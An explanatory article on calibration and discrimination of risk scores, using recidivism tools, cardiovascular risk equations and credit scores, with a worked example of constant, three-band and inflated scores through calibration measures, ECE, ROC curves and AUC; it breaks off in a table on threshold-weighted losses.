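# Calibration and Discrimination in Risk Scores, and Why a Constant Prediction Can Be Perfectly Calibrated

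## What a risk score is and how it is judged

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a person or other case is to have some outcome, such as a new arrest after release from prison, a heart attack within ten years, or a default on a loan. The number may be a probability, like 30%, or only a point total on a scale.

Statisticians judge such scores mainly on two properties. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and what then happens. *What is Validation?*, a US Bureau of Justice Assistance guide for agencies that adopt these tools, gives the example of a group of released prisoners scored at a 40% risk of recidivism, meaning a return to crime. If the tool is calibrated, about 40 in every 100 of them should reoffend. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates people who have the outcome from people who do not, and is unrelated to unfair treatment. A score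 can have one property without the other.

### Who uses risk scores

American courts consult risk scores when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, and probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Federal prisons use PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in *Federal Prisons* (2026). A prisoner's total comes from 15 factors. Four are fixed, such as age at assessment, and eleven can change during a sentence, such as misconduct in prison. Cut points divide the totals into four levels: minimum, low, medium and high. Prisoners at medium or high must petition the warden before the prison will apply their earned time credits towards an earlier transfer out.

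PATTERN totals are points, not probabilities. On the score sheet that took effect in May 2022, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), women's totals on the general scale run from −27 to 102; 8 to 38 is low and 39 to 52 is medium. A woman with 42 points is at the medium level. If she completes two or three qualifying programmes, she loses 4 points and drops to low, unless a separate scale for violent offences puts her higher. To attach a probability of rearrest to a total of 42, someone has to follow women with about that total after their release and count how many are rearrested.

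In England and Wales, prison and probation staff see risk scores as percentages. The *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* of His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), in its March 2026 version, covers several predictors of proven reoffending within two years. One estimates the chance of a seriously harmful offence, and its "very high" band starts at 6.9%. Another estimates the chance of any violent offence, down to common assault, and its "low" band extends up to 29%. The bands differ so much because serious offences are rare. The average score for serious reoffending among people under supervision in the community was about 1.6% in June 2023, so a score of 6.9% is more than four times the average. HMPPS tells its staff to treat the score as a starting point and to weigh the person's circumstances and how soon harm might occur.

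Lenders also use points, but their scale runs in the opposite direction. According to *What is a credit score?* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), most American credit scores lie between 300 and 850, and a higher score means the borrower is more likely to repay. Banks use the score to decide whether to offer a mortgage or credit card, and to set the interest rate and credit limit.

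### How a threshold turns a score into a decision

In most other settings, somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which they flag a case or act on it. For example, doctors in the United States now estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with a set of equations called PREVENT-ASCVD. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises how the 2026 American guideline uses this estimate for adults without known disease of the arteries. Between 3% and 5%, the doctor and patient should discuss a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. At 5% or more the doctor should start one, and at 10% or more it should be a high-intensity one. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% therefore get different advice, although their estimated risks are almost the same.

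People choose the threshold for acting on a risk score, and they can change it without changing the score. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks family doctors to prioritise people for a full assessment if their estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. In July 2014, NICE lowered the risk at which it recommends statins for prevention from 20% to 10%. This made patients with a 15% risk candidates for treatment, although their risk had not changed.

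### Why one case cannot settle whether a probability was right

A probability for a single person is hard to check because the outcome is only yes or no. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), quotes the typical output of a program for assessing violence, a best estimate of 26% that a named individual will commit a violent act in the next several months. Either outcome is consistent with that estimate, and would also be consistent with 5% or 60%, because one case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

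Dawid discusses a card game that critics of violence risk tools had put forward. The player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so his chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals, his actual win rate will nearly always fall between 74% and 76%. Over 100 deals, the usual range widens to between 66% and 82%. The critics applied the same calculation to a single deal and got a margin of error from 12% to 99%, which they took as a sign that such tools are of little use for individuals. Dawid replies that the win rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, and no interval usefully describes that. The 75% is still the right probability for a single deal, but it takes many deals to check it.

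Checking a risk score requires a group of people. The textbook chapter *Risk Predictions* describes scoring each person, following them until the outcome has or has not happened, and comparing the predictions with the outcomes. In its worked example, about an imaginary cancer, one laboratory gives the 100 highest-risk patients a 50% chance of recurrence and another gives the same patients a 25% chance. The cancer returns in 33 of them. No single patient's result contradicts either laboratory, but across the group the first prediction is far too high and the second somewhat too low.

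This check compares forecasts with outcomes, so it does not need a "true" probability for each person, which is hard to define. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. One could use the death rate among men of Sam's age, or among men of his age who smoke as he does, or also match on diet and exercise. These rates may differ, but each is correct for its group. With enough detail, the group contains only Sam, and there is no rate left to measure. Two scores can therefore give the same person different probabilities and both pass a check against outcomes.

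### Three scores for the same thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 300 of them reoffend within two years. The share of a population that has the outcome is its *base rate*, here 30%. Real base rates depend heavily on which outcomes officials count and how long they track people. About 45% of people who leave US federal prisons have a new arrest or return to prison within three years, according to Bureau of Prisons data cited by GAO. Fewer than 0.5% of the people HMPPS manages commit a further offence serious enough to trigger a formal review.

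Three imaginary tools score the thousand people. The *constant score* gives everybody 30%. The *three-band score* sorts people into low, middle and high bands and gives them 10%, 30% and 70%. The *inflated score* uses the same bands but gives them 40%, 60% and 90%.

| Band | People | Reoffend within two years | Constant score | Three-band score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
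| Middle | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| High | 200 | 140 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | | | |

In the low band, 40 of 400 people (10%) reoffended, and the three-band score matches the count in this band and in the other two. The inflated score predicts 160 reoffenders in the low band, 240 in the middle band and 180 in the high band, a total of 580, while 300 people reoffended.

### Counting the errors

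Suppose a probation service flags everyone whose three-band score is above 50%. It flags the 200 people who scored 70%, but not the other 800. Two years later, it can sort all 1,000 people by whether it flagged them and by outcome.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 160 (false negatives) | 640 (true negatives) | 800 |
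| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 140 of 200, or 70%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the service flagged, here 60 of 700, or 8.6%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom it did not flag, here 160 of 300, or 53.3%. Singh (2013), which covers tools that assess the risk of violence, lists the complements of these two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome who were flagged, here 46.7%, and *specificity* is the share of people without the outcome who were not flagged, here 91.4%.

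Seven in ten flags were correct, yet the service missed more than half of the people who reoffended. Of the 160 people it missed, 120 were in the middle band. People in that band are less likely to reoffend than those in the high band, but there are twice as many of them.

Whether a PPV of 70% is good depends on the base rate. The Bureau of Justice Assistance compares a risk tool to a guide for buying corn seed. A guide whose picks grow 50% of the time is very good if only 10% of all seeds would grow, even though 50% seems no better than a coin toss. In the risk score example, picking people at random would give a PPV of 30%, so the flag more than doubles it.

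Moving the threshold changes every figure, even though the scores stay the same. If the service had flagged everyone above 20%, it would also have included the middle band, for a total of 600 people, of whom 260 reoffended. The false negative rate would have fallen to 13.3%, the false positive rate would have risen to 48.6%, and the PPV would have dropped to 43.3%. Singh criticizes sensitivity and specificity for assuming a single cut-off, when many violence risk tools sort people into several categories. PATTERN has four levels, so it has three cut points and three possible tables.

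A service that used the inflated score and kept its 50% threshold would flag the same 600 people, because the middle band's score is now 60%. With the constant score, it would flag nobody.

The equations that American doctors used before PREVENT overestimated the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke by 40% to 50%, according to the chair of the committee that wrote the new guideline, quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026). The committee changed the equations and lowered the treatment thresholds in the same document, which was sensible because a threshold suited to inflated estimates would be too high for accurate ones.

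*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) treats a stated risk of 70% as misleading unless the predicted event happens in about seven of ten such cases, however well the model ranks patients. The inflated score fails this standard. *Risk Predictions* considers a model useless for deciding who needs chemotherapy if it gives every cancer patient the same risk, even if it is perfectly calibrated. The constant score has this flaw. *Discrimination and Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a guide for doctors in the medical journal JAMA, asks for adequate discrimination and calibration, and the three-band score has both.

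People who use scores cannot always get one like that. They may have to choose between a single number that is correct for the group as a whole but the same for everyone in it, and a set of numbers that ranks people correctly but overstates the risk for every band. Which is better may depend on what the score is used for.

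## What calibration requires

### The definition

Let S be a person's score and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if the person reoffends and Y = 0 if not. A score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s that the score takes.

A risk score is calibrated if, among people whose score is s, the probability of the outcome is s. For example, 10% of people with a score of 10% should have the outcome, and the same match must hold for every other score in use.

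Calibration requires one check for each value a score takes. The three-band score passes all three of its checks because each value matches the rate in its band. The constant score has only one check, which it passes because its value is the base rate. The inflated score fails every check because each of its values is higher than the rate in its band.

Even when a score is perfectly calibrated, observed rates rarely match predicted risks exactly. Calibration is defined by underlying probabilities, but an analyst sees only counts. If each of 400 people has a 10% chance of reoffending, the number who do will usually fall between 28 and 52. Anyone checking a real score therefore has to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter.

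### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues ordered the meanings of calibration into four levels. A score that meets one level also meets all the looser ones.

*Mean calibration*, the loosest form, requires only that the average score equal the base rate. The inflated score fails even this, because it averages 58% against a base rate of 30%. But a score can pass while being badly wrong. If a tool gave the three bands 2%, 28% and 90%, its average would be exactly 30%, but its scores would be much too low for the low band and much too high for the high band.

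*Weak calibration* also takes the spread of the scores into account. The analyst converts each probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fits a straight line to the outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score.

The *calibration slope* is b, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated. The *calibration intercept* is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the scores are too high on average. The guide to the R package CalibrationCurves gives both formulas. The tool with scores of 2%, 28% and 90% has an intercept of 0 but a slope of about 0.50. The inflated score has an intercept of −1.41 and a slope of 1.11, so it is far too high overall but its spread is nearly right. The constant score has no slope because fitting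 a line requires at least two different values.

Slopes below 1 are common because modellers often fit overly complex models to too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model built on 100 patients and tested it on 10,000 new ones. It had a slope of 0.80, and it predicted an average risk of 55% when 49% of the patients had the outcome. A model built on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00 when tested on the same number of new patients.

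A calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee that predicted risks match observed rates. Scores of 12.6%, 26.2% and 72.3% for the three bands give exactly those values, although the observed rates are 10%, 30% and 70%. Van Calster and colleagues produced the same problem by simulating 10,000 patients for whom the effect of one measurement followed a curve, then fitting a model that treated it as a straight line. The intercept and slope were perfect on those patients, as they always are when a modeller checks an ordinary logistic regression on the data used to fit it, and only a more flexible calibration curve revealed the error.

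*Moderate calibration* is the property defined at the start of this section, that among people with the same score, the observed rate equals the score. This is what people usually mean by "calibrated", and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses the word this way, with the same formula.

*Strong calibration* requires the score to match the observed rate for every combination of predictors, the facts about a person that the model uses. Suppose the three-band tool uses age, and the high band contains 100 people under 25, of whom 85 reoffend, and 100 older people, of whom 55 reoffend. The band's overall rate is 70%, so the score is moderately calibrated, but it is 15 points too low for the younger group and 15 points too high for the older one. Checking calibration separately for men and women, or by race, is a partial test of strong calibration.

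Patients asking about their own risk would want strong calibration, but Van Calster and colleagues consider it utopian because it requires the exactly correct form of the model and practically unlimited data. In one simulation, four predictors with three values each gave 81 possible combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed rate was either 0% or 100%. Even with 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed rates did not match the predictions. They matched only when both groups had 10 million patients. Aiming for strong calibration can also lead modellers to build complicated models that do worse on new patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead, and they prove that acting on a moderately calibrated score does at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or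 treating no one.

### Plots and tests

A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, shows the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated score's points lie on the diagonal. The three-band score has three points there and the constant score has one. The inflated score's points are 30, 30 and 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

Many scores take hundreds of values, with only a few people at each. The analyst can group people with similar scores, often into tenths, or draw a smooth curve that estimates the rate at each score from people with similar scores. *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2013) tested such curves in simulations with 500, 1,000 and 10,000 people. The curves revealed moderately curved effects that the model had missed, and overfitting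 when the researchers applied the model to new people. These patterns were clearer in larger samples and with more common outcomes.

Calibration plots are unreliable in small samples. Van Calster and colleagues built a model on 10,000 patients and tested it on 100 new ones, and the calibration slope came out at 0.75 although the model was almost exactly right. They recommend at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. Rare outcomes require much larger samples to reach these numbers: if 1.6% of people commit a serious offence, finding 200 cases means following about 12,500 people.

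The *Hosmer-Lemeshow test* turns the comparison into a single statistic. As Austin and Steyerberg describe it, the analyst usually sorts people into ten groups of about equal size by predicted risk and compares expected with observed counts. For a group of n people with e expected and o observed outcomes, the contribution is

(o − e)² / (e × (1 − e/n)).

The inflated score's test statistic is the sum of 150 for the low band, 150 for the middle and 89 for the high, a total of 389. For a calibrated score fixed before anyone saw the data, the total would exceed 7.8 in only about 5% of samples, so the test decisively rejects the inflated score.

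The test is much less informative about smaller errors. The scores of 12.6%, 26.2% and 72.3% get a total of 6.0, which is not enough to reject them. With 10,000 people and the same rates, the total would be 60 and the test would reject the scores, although they would be just as wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) advises against the test because it depends on artificial groups, often misses real errors and gives a p-value that does not indicate the type or size of the error. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared about 30 tests in simulations and found several that detected bad models well without raising too many false alarms, but still concluded that analysts should also look at a calibration plot.

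### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers mostly use the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which measures the size of the error directly. In its exact form it is the average, over all people, of the gap between the score and the true rate at that score. To estimate it, the analyst divides the scores into bins and computes

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |oᵢ − sᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of people in bin i, N is the total number of people, oᵢ is the observed rate in the bin and sᵢ is its average score. With one bin for each band, the inflated score has

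ECE = 0.4 × |0.10 − 0.40| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.60| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.28.

On average, the inflated score differs from the observed rate by 28 percentage points. This equals the gap between its average of 58% and the base rate of 30%, because all its errors are overestimates. The table gives all the measures for the example scores.

| Score for low, middle and high band | Average score | Intercept | Slope | Hosmer-Lemeshow | ECE |
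|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-band score: 10%, 30%, 70% | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant score: 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated score: 40%, 60%, 90% | 58% | −1.41 | 1.11 | 389 | 0.28 |
| 2%, 28%, 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 220 | 0.08 |
| 12.6%, 26.2%, 72.3% | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.03 |

ECE does not show the direction of an error, but the intercept does. The direction matters because overstating risk leads to too much intervention and understating it leads to too little.

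For a program that picks one answer from many, such as one that names the object in a photograph, researchers usually apply ECE to the probability the program gives its top answer. The outcome is then whether that answer was right. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that this leaves all the other probabilities unchecked. A doctor, for example, may care a great deal about the probability of the second most likely disease.

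### Problems with binned ECE

The three-band score has only three values, so each value can be its own bin. A score with thousands of values has to be grouped into bins, and the calibration result depends on how they are chosen.

Wide bins hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. If an analyst put everyone with the 2%, 28% and 90% scores into one bin, the average score and the observed rate would both be 30% and ECE would be 0 instead of 0.08. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning cannot raise the apparent error, because the gap between two averages is never larger than the average gap.

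Narrow bins can make a perfectly calibrated score look miscalibrated. Suppose all the score's values are close to 50%. If each bin holds ten people, the observed rate in a bin will often be 40% or 60% by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance errors do not cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.12. With 100 people per bin it is about 0.04, and with 1,000 about 0.013. According to *V-ECE* (2026), this is why the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove that if the analyst keeps narrowing the bins so that each holds only a limited number of people, the estimate stays above a "noise floor" no matter how much data is collected. They also warn that an analyst who can choose the bins can fudge the result, which is a problem if a regulator wants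 a common standard.

These choices can change practical conclusions. Nixon and colleagues measured the calibration of image-recognition models in many ways, and the ranking of methods for correcting the models' probabilities changed drastically with the measure. Equal-width bins also work poorly for such models because the probabilities cluster near 100%, so one or two bins determine most of the result. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave more stable rankings as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50.

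Even with unlimited data, ECE can also jump when scores barely change. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The first never has the outcome and the second always does. A score of 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, so ECE is 0. If the scores change to 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second, the difference is too small to matter in practice. But now no one with a score of 49.9% has the outcome and everyone with 50.1% does, so ECE rises to 0.499. Binning the scores makes ECE depend on the number of bins. With two bins, the boundary falls at 50%, between the two scores, and ECE is 0.499. With three, both scores fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. The result keeps alternating as the number of bins goes from even to odd.

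The example also suggests why ECE is so hard to estimate for a score with a continuous range of values. When no two people share a score, the data cannot rule out that the true rate jumps up and down between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, make this precise for the form of ECE that squares the gaps, adapting earlier work. If a score can take any value around 50%, every method of estimating its ECE is wrong by about 0.125 or more on average in some population, however large the sample. To do better, an analyst has to assume that the true rate changes smoothly with the score, which is often reasonable but cannot be proved from the data.

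### Alternatives to ECE

Gopalan and Hu list four requirements for a measure of calibration error. It should preserve the benefits of calibration for people who make decisions with the score, be easy to estimate from data, change little when the predictions change little, and extend to cases with more than two possible outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) meets only the first requirement, and no known measure meets all four.

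The *smooth calibration error* meets the first three. Like ECE, it can be computed by multiplying each person's error (the outcome minus the score) by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the score, then averaging the results. ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. For the pair of scores 49.9% and 50.1%, the largest average is 0.499, with a weight of −1 for the first score and +1 for the second. The smooth calibration error is the largest average when the weight can change by no more than the score does. Between 49.9% and 50.1% the weight can then change by only 0.002, which reduces the measured error to about 0.0005. For the inflated score, both measures are 0.28, because its errors are all in the same direction and a constant weight of −1 already gives the largest average.

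The survey also covers the *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the score perfectly calibrated. For the 49.9% and 50.1% pair it is 0.001, because moving both to 50% is enough. For the inflated score it is 0.28. This measure is intuitive, but it cannot be determined from predictions and outcomes alone. Two scores with identical records of predictions and outcomes can have distances of 0.1 and less than 0.02, depending on which people share a score. The smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance the records allow, so it can serve as a practical substitute.

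The survey also covers *calibration decision loss*, the most anyone could lose, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, by trusting the score instead of correcting it first. It is never more than twice the ECE. It has a clear practical meaning, but like ECE, it can change abruptly when the scores change slightly, and it is just as hard to estimate.

Two other measures avoid bins by sorting people by their scores. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of people, and measure how far it gets from zero. For the inflated score, the total falls by about 0.12 over the low band, another 0.12 over the middle band and 0.04 over the high band, ending at −0.28. For the score with 2%, 28% and 90%, it rises to about 0.04 and then returns to zero. If a score is calibrated, the largest deviation shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so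 there is no noise floor.

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, *rankECE*, multiplies each person's error by the error of the next person in the sorted list and averages the products. If the score is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. Where the score is too high, both errors tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared form of ECE, and it is close to that value if the true error changes smoothly with the score. It can miss errors that alternate in sign between neighbouring scores, as the impossibility result implies. In tests on predicting whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive, it came closer to the true value than binned estimates did.

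For a score with only a few values, a table of predicted and observed rates is more useful than any of these single-number measures. They are most useful for comparing many models, or for scores with too many values to list.

### Population, period and outcome

A score is calibrated only with respect to a particular set of outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated for a given set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. The same score can therefore be calibrated in one place and miscalibrated in another.

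Suppose a second prison releases 200 people from the low band, 400 from the middle band and 400 from the high band, and each band reoffends at the same rate as before. Now 420 of the 1,000 reoffend, so the three-band score is still calibrated, but the constant score of 30% is 12 points too low. The bands capture everything that differs between these two prisons, but a model's predictors often explain only part of the difference between hospitals or regions, according to the 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues. They describe a model for narrowed heart arteries built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. It overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck, and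 its predicted risks were too extreme.

Checking calibration on the original data is not enough, because a model's average prediction will match the base rate in the population it comes from. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore treats calibration as less important there than in a new setting.

A score has to state a follow-up period, since more people will have reoffended after three years than after two. If 60 more of the 1,000 people reoffend in the third year, the rate rises to 36%, and a calibrated two-year score is too low for three years. A score can also lose calibration when conditions change. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment in Europe, where clinics began transferring fewer embryos and freezing more of them, which can make older predictions of success inaccurate. Risk models for heart surgery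 have had this problem for years. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, statisticians periodically re-estimate the STS models, and many researchers have recalibrated the similar EuroSCORE II.

Calibration also requires choosing an outcome. Höltgen notes that a forecast of rain depends on how much rain counts and where someone measures it. For recidivism tools, the outcome is often a new arrest, because agencies have records of arrests and not of crimes. Suppose the running example counts arrests, and police arrest three quarters of the people who commit a new crime and no one else. The rates of new crime in the three bands are then about 13%, 40% and 93%. The three-band score has an ECE of 0 for arrest but 0.10 for crime, because it underestimates crime in every band. Arrests of innocent people would push the error in the other direction. If police arrest a larger share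 of offenders in some neighbourhoods than in others, two people with the same score can have different chances of committing a crime, and nobody could detect this from arrest records alone.

Scores that are only points, such as PATTERN totals and American credit scores, are neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because they give no predicted rate to compare with the observed one. The same is true of a label such as "medium". If an agency publishes a table with a predicted three-year rearrest rate of 35% for people with a PATTERN total of 42, others can compare that rate with the observed rate among people the agency releases with that total.

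## What discrimination and accuracy measure

PATTERN totals are points, not probabilities, so they cannot be calibrated. An analyst can still measure how well they discriminate, because discrimination depends only on the order in which a score ranks people.

### The ROC curve

Analysts usually start with the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, a plot from signal detection theory. It shows sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The three-band score allows four thresholds, so its curve has four points.

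| Whom the service flags | Reoffenders flagged | Sensitivity | Others flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0 of 700 | 0% |
| High band | 140 of 300 | 46.7% | 60 of 700 | 8.6% |
| High and middle bands | 260 of 300 | 86.7% | 340 of 700 | 48.6% |
| Everybody | 300 of 300 | 100% | 700 of 700 | 100% |

The curve joins the points with straight lines. A score that perfectly separated reoffenders from everyone else would have a curve that ran up the left edge and along the top. A score that did not separate them at all would have a curve on the diagonal, because any threshold would flag the same share of both groups.

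The *AUC* is the area under this curve. For the three-band score, the areas under the three line segments are 0.020, 0.267 and 0.480, which add up to 0.767.

The same procedure works for scores measured in points. Pencina and D'Agostino (2015), in *Evaluating Discrimination of Risk Prediction Models*, describe a stroke score that ran from 0 to 5 or more in a study of patients with heart failure. Treating a total of 1 or more as high risk gives one point on the score's curve, treating 2 or more as high risk gives the next, and so on.

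### AUC as a comparison of pairs

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Doctors often call it the C statistic, for "concordance", because it can be defined by comparing pairs in this way.

The running example has 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs.

| Reoffender's band | Reoffender scores higher | Tie | Reoffender scores lower |
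|---|---|---|---|
| High (140 people) | 140 × 640 = 89,600 | 140 × 60 = 8,400 | 0 |
| Middle (120 people) | 120 × 360 = 43,200 | 120 × 280 = 33,600 | 120 × 60 = 7,200 |
| Low (40 people) | 0 | 40 × 360 = 14,400 | 40 × 340 = 13,600 |
| All | 132,800 | 56,400 | 20,800 |

The AUC is (132,800 + 28,200) / 210,000 = 0.767, the same as the area under the ROC curve. The two match because the ROC plot can be divided into 210,000 equal cells, one for each pair of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. The reoffenders are ordered along the vertical axis and the others along the horizontal axis, both starting from the highest score. The pairs in which the reoffender scores higher lie under the curve, and the tied pairs form rectangles that the curve cuts diagonally in half.

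The constant score ties all 210,000 pairs, so its AUC is 0.5. The inflated score has the same AUC as the three-band score, 0.767, because both rank people in the same order.

### Why changing the scale leaves AUC unchanged

The result for the inflated score holds for any *strictly increasing* change of scale, meaning a function f for which f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b. For any threshold t, a person's score S is above t exactly when f(S) is above f(t), so flagging everyone above f(t) on the new scale selects the same people, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. No threshold on the new scale can select a group that the old scale could not, because the order of the people has not changed. The two ROC curves are therefore identical, and so are the areas under them.

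*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this argument to show that recalibration cannot make a recidivism tool better at telling people apart. A remapping that gives two different scores the same value can make it worse. If the three-band tool gave its low and middle bands the same score, the AUC would fall to 0.690, because some pairs it had ranked correctly would become ties. A remapping that reverses the order turns an AUC of 0.767 into 0.233. High American credit scores mean low risk, so an analyst who uses them to predict default has to reverse them first.

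A high AUC does not show whether the stated risks are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who relied on the new numbers would advise against the more extensive operation even for women at extremely high risk.

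Actual risks can also differ between groups in which a score has a similar AUC. In the heart failure study, the stroke score had C statistics of 0.62 to 0.71 among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 0.63 to 0.69 among the others. But Pencina and D'Agostino point out that a "low risk" label was more reassuring for patients without atrial fibrillation. Among patients labeled low risk, 19% to 27% of those without atrial fibrillation had a stroke or another of the study's outcomes within five years, compared with 24% to 39% of those with it.

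### Accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of people whom a score classifies correctly. It requires a threshold, so it depends on both the order of the scores and their values. With a threshold of 50%, the three example scores give these results:

| Score | AUC | People flagged | Reoffenders flagged | Others not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-band score | 0.767 | 200 | 140 | 640 | 78% |
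| Constant score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 70% |
| Inflated score | 0.767 | 600 | 260 | 360 | 62% |

The constant score is less accurate than the three-band score because it cannot separate people. The inflated score separates people as well as the three-band score does, but it is less accurate because it moves the middle band, where most people do not reoffend, above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, its accuracy would match the three-band score's 78%. Calibration errors affect accuracy only if they put people on the wrong side of the threshold.

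A useless score can have high accuracy when the outcome is rare. If 1.6% of people commit a serious offence, a service that flags nobody is right 98.4% of the time. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, consider accuracy inappropriate in such cases if the rare outcome is the one of interest.

Accuracy also treats a missed reoffender and a false alarm as equally bad. A service that considers a miss four times as bad should flag everyone whose risk is above 20%. With the three-band score, it would flag 600 of the thousand people and classify 62% of the thousand correctly. If a tool understated the risks of the three bands as 5%, 15% and 50%, the service would flag only the high band and classify 78% correctly. But it would miss 160 reoffenders instead of 40, and if each miss counts as four false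 alarms, its errors would add up to 700 instead of 500. Correcting the tool's probabilities would improve the service's decisions but lower its accuracy.

At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX had an accuracy of 79%, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Recalibration brought its probabilities closer to the observed rates. The AUC stayed the same and the model missed fewer cancers, but its accuracy fell markedly.

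Authors do not always use these terms the same way. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) calls the property that AUC measures "ranking" and uses "discrimination" for measures of decisions at a threshold, such as sensitivity and PPV.

### Does AUC treat all scores alike?

AUC combines all thresholds into one number, so a score can have a higher AUC than another and still be worse at the thresholds people use. Suppose a two-band tool puts 150 people in its top band, 130 of whom reoffend, and everyone else in its bottom band. Its AUC is 0.702, lower than the three-band score's 0.767. But if a supervision programme has only 150 places, the two-band tool's top band would fill them, and 130 of those people would reoffend. Choosing 150 people at random from the three-band score's high band would include about 105 who reoffend.

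The ROC curves of the two tools cross. The two-band tool is better at false positive rates below 8.6% and the three-band score is better above that. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossing to be common, because people usually compare tools that perform about equally well. He cites a comparison on ten datasets in which a single method was best at every threshold on only one dataset.

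Hand's main objection to AUC is that it weighs misses against false alarms differently for different risk scores. Choosing a threshold implies a view of how bad each error is. Flagging everyone above 10% makes sense if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and flagging everyone above 30% makes sense if it is about 2.3 times as bad. An analyst who doesn't know how bad each error will be can calculate the loss at several thresholds and average the results. Hand proves that AUC corresponds to one such average, in which each threshold is weighted by the share of people with that predicted risk.

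In the running example, let the losses from the two errors add up to 1, so that at a threshold of 10% a false alarm has a loss of 0.1 and a miss has a loss of 0.9. The service flags people whose risk is exactly at the threshold, although not flagging them would give the same expected loss.

| Threshold | Weight | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
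| 10% | 40% | 700 × 0.1 = 70 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 70 |
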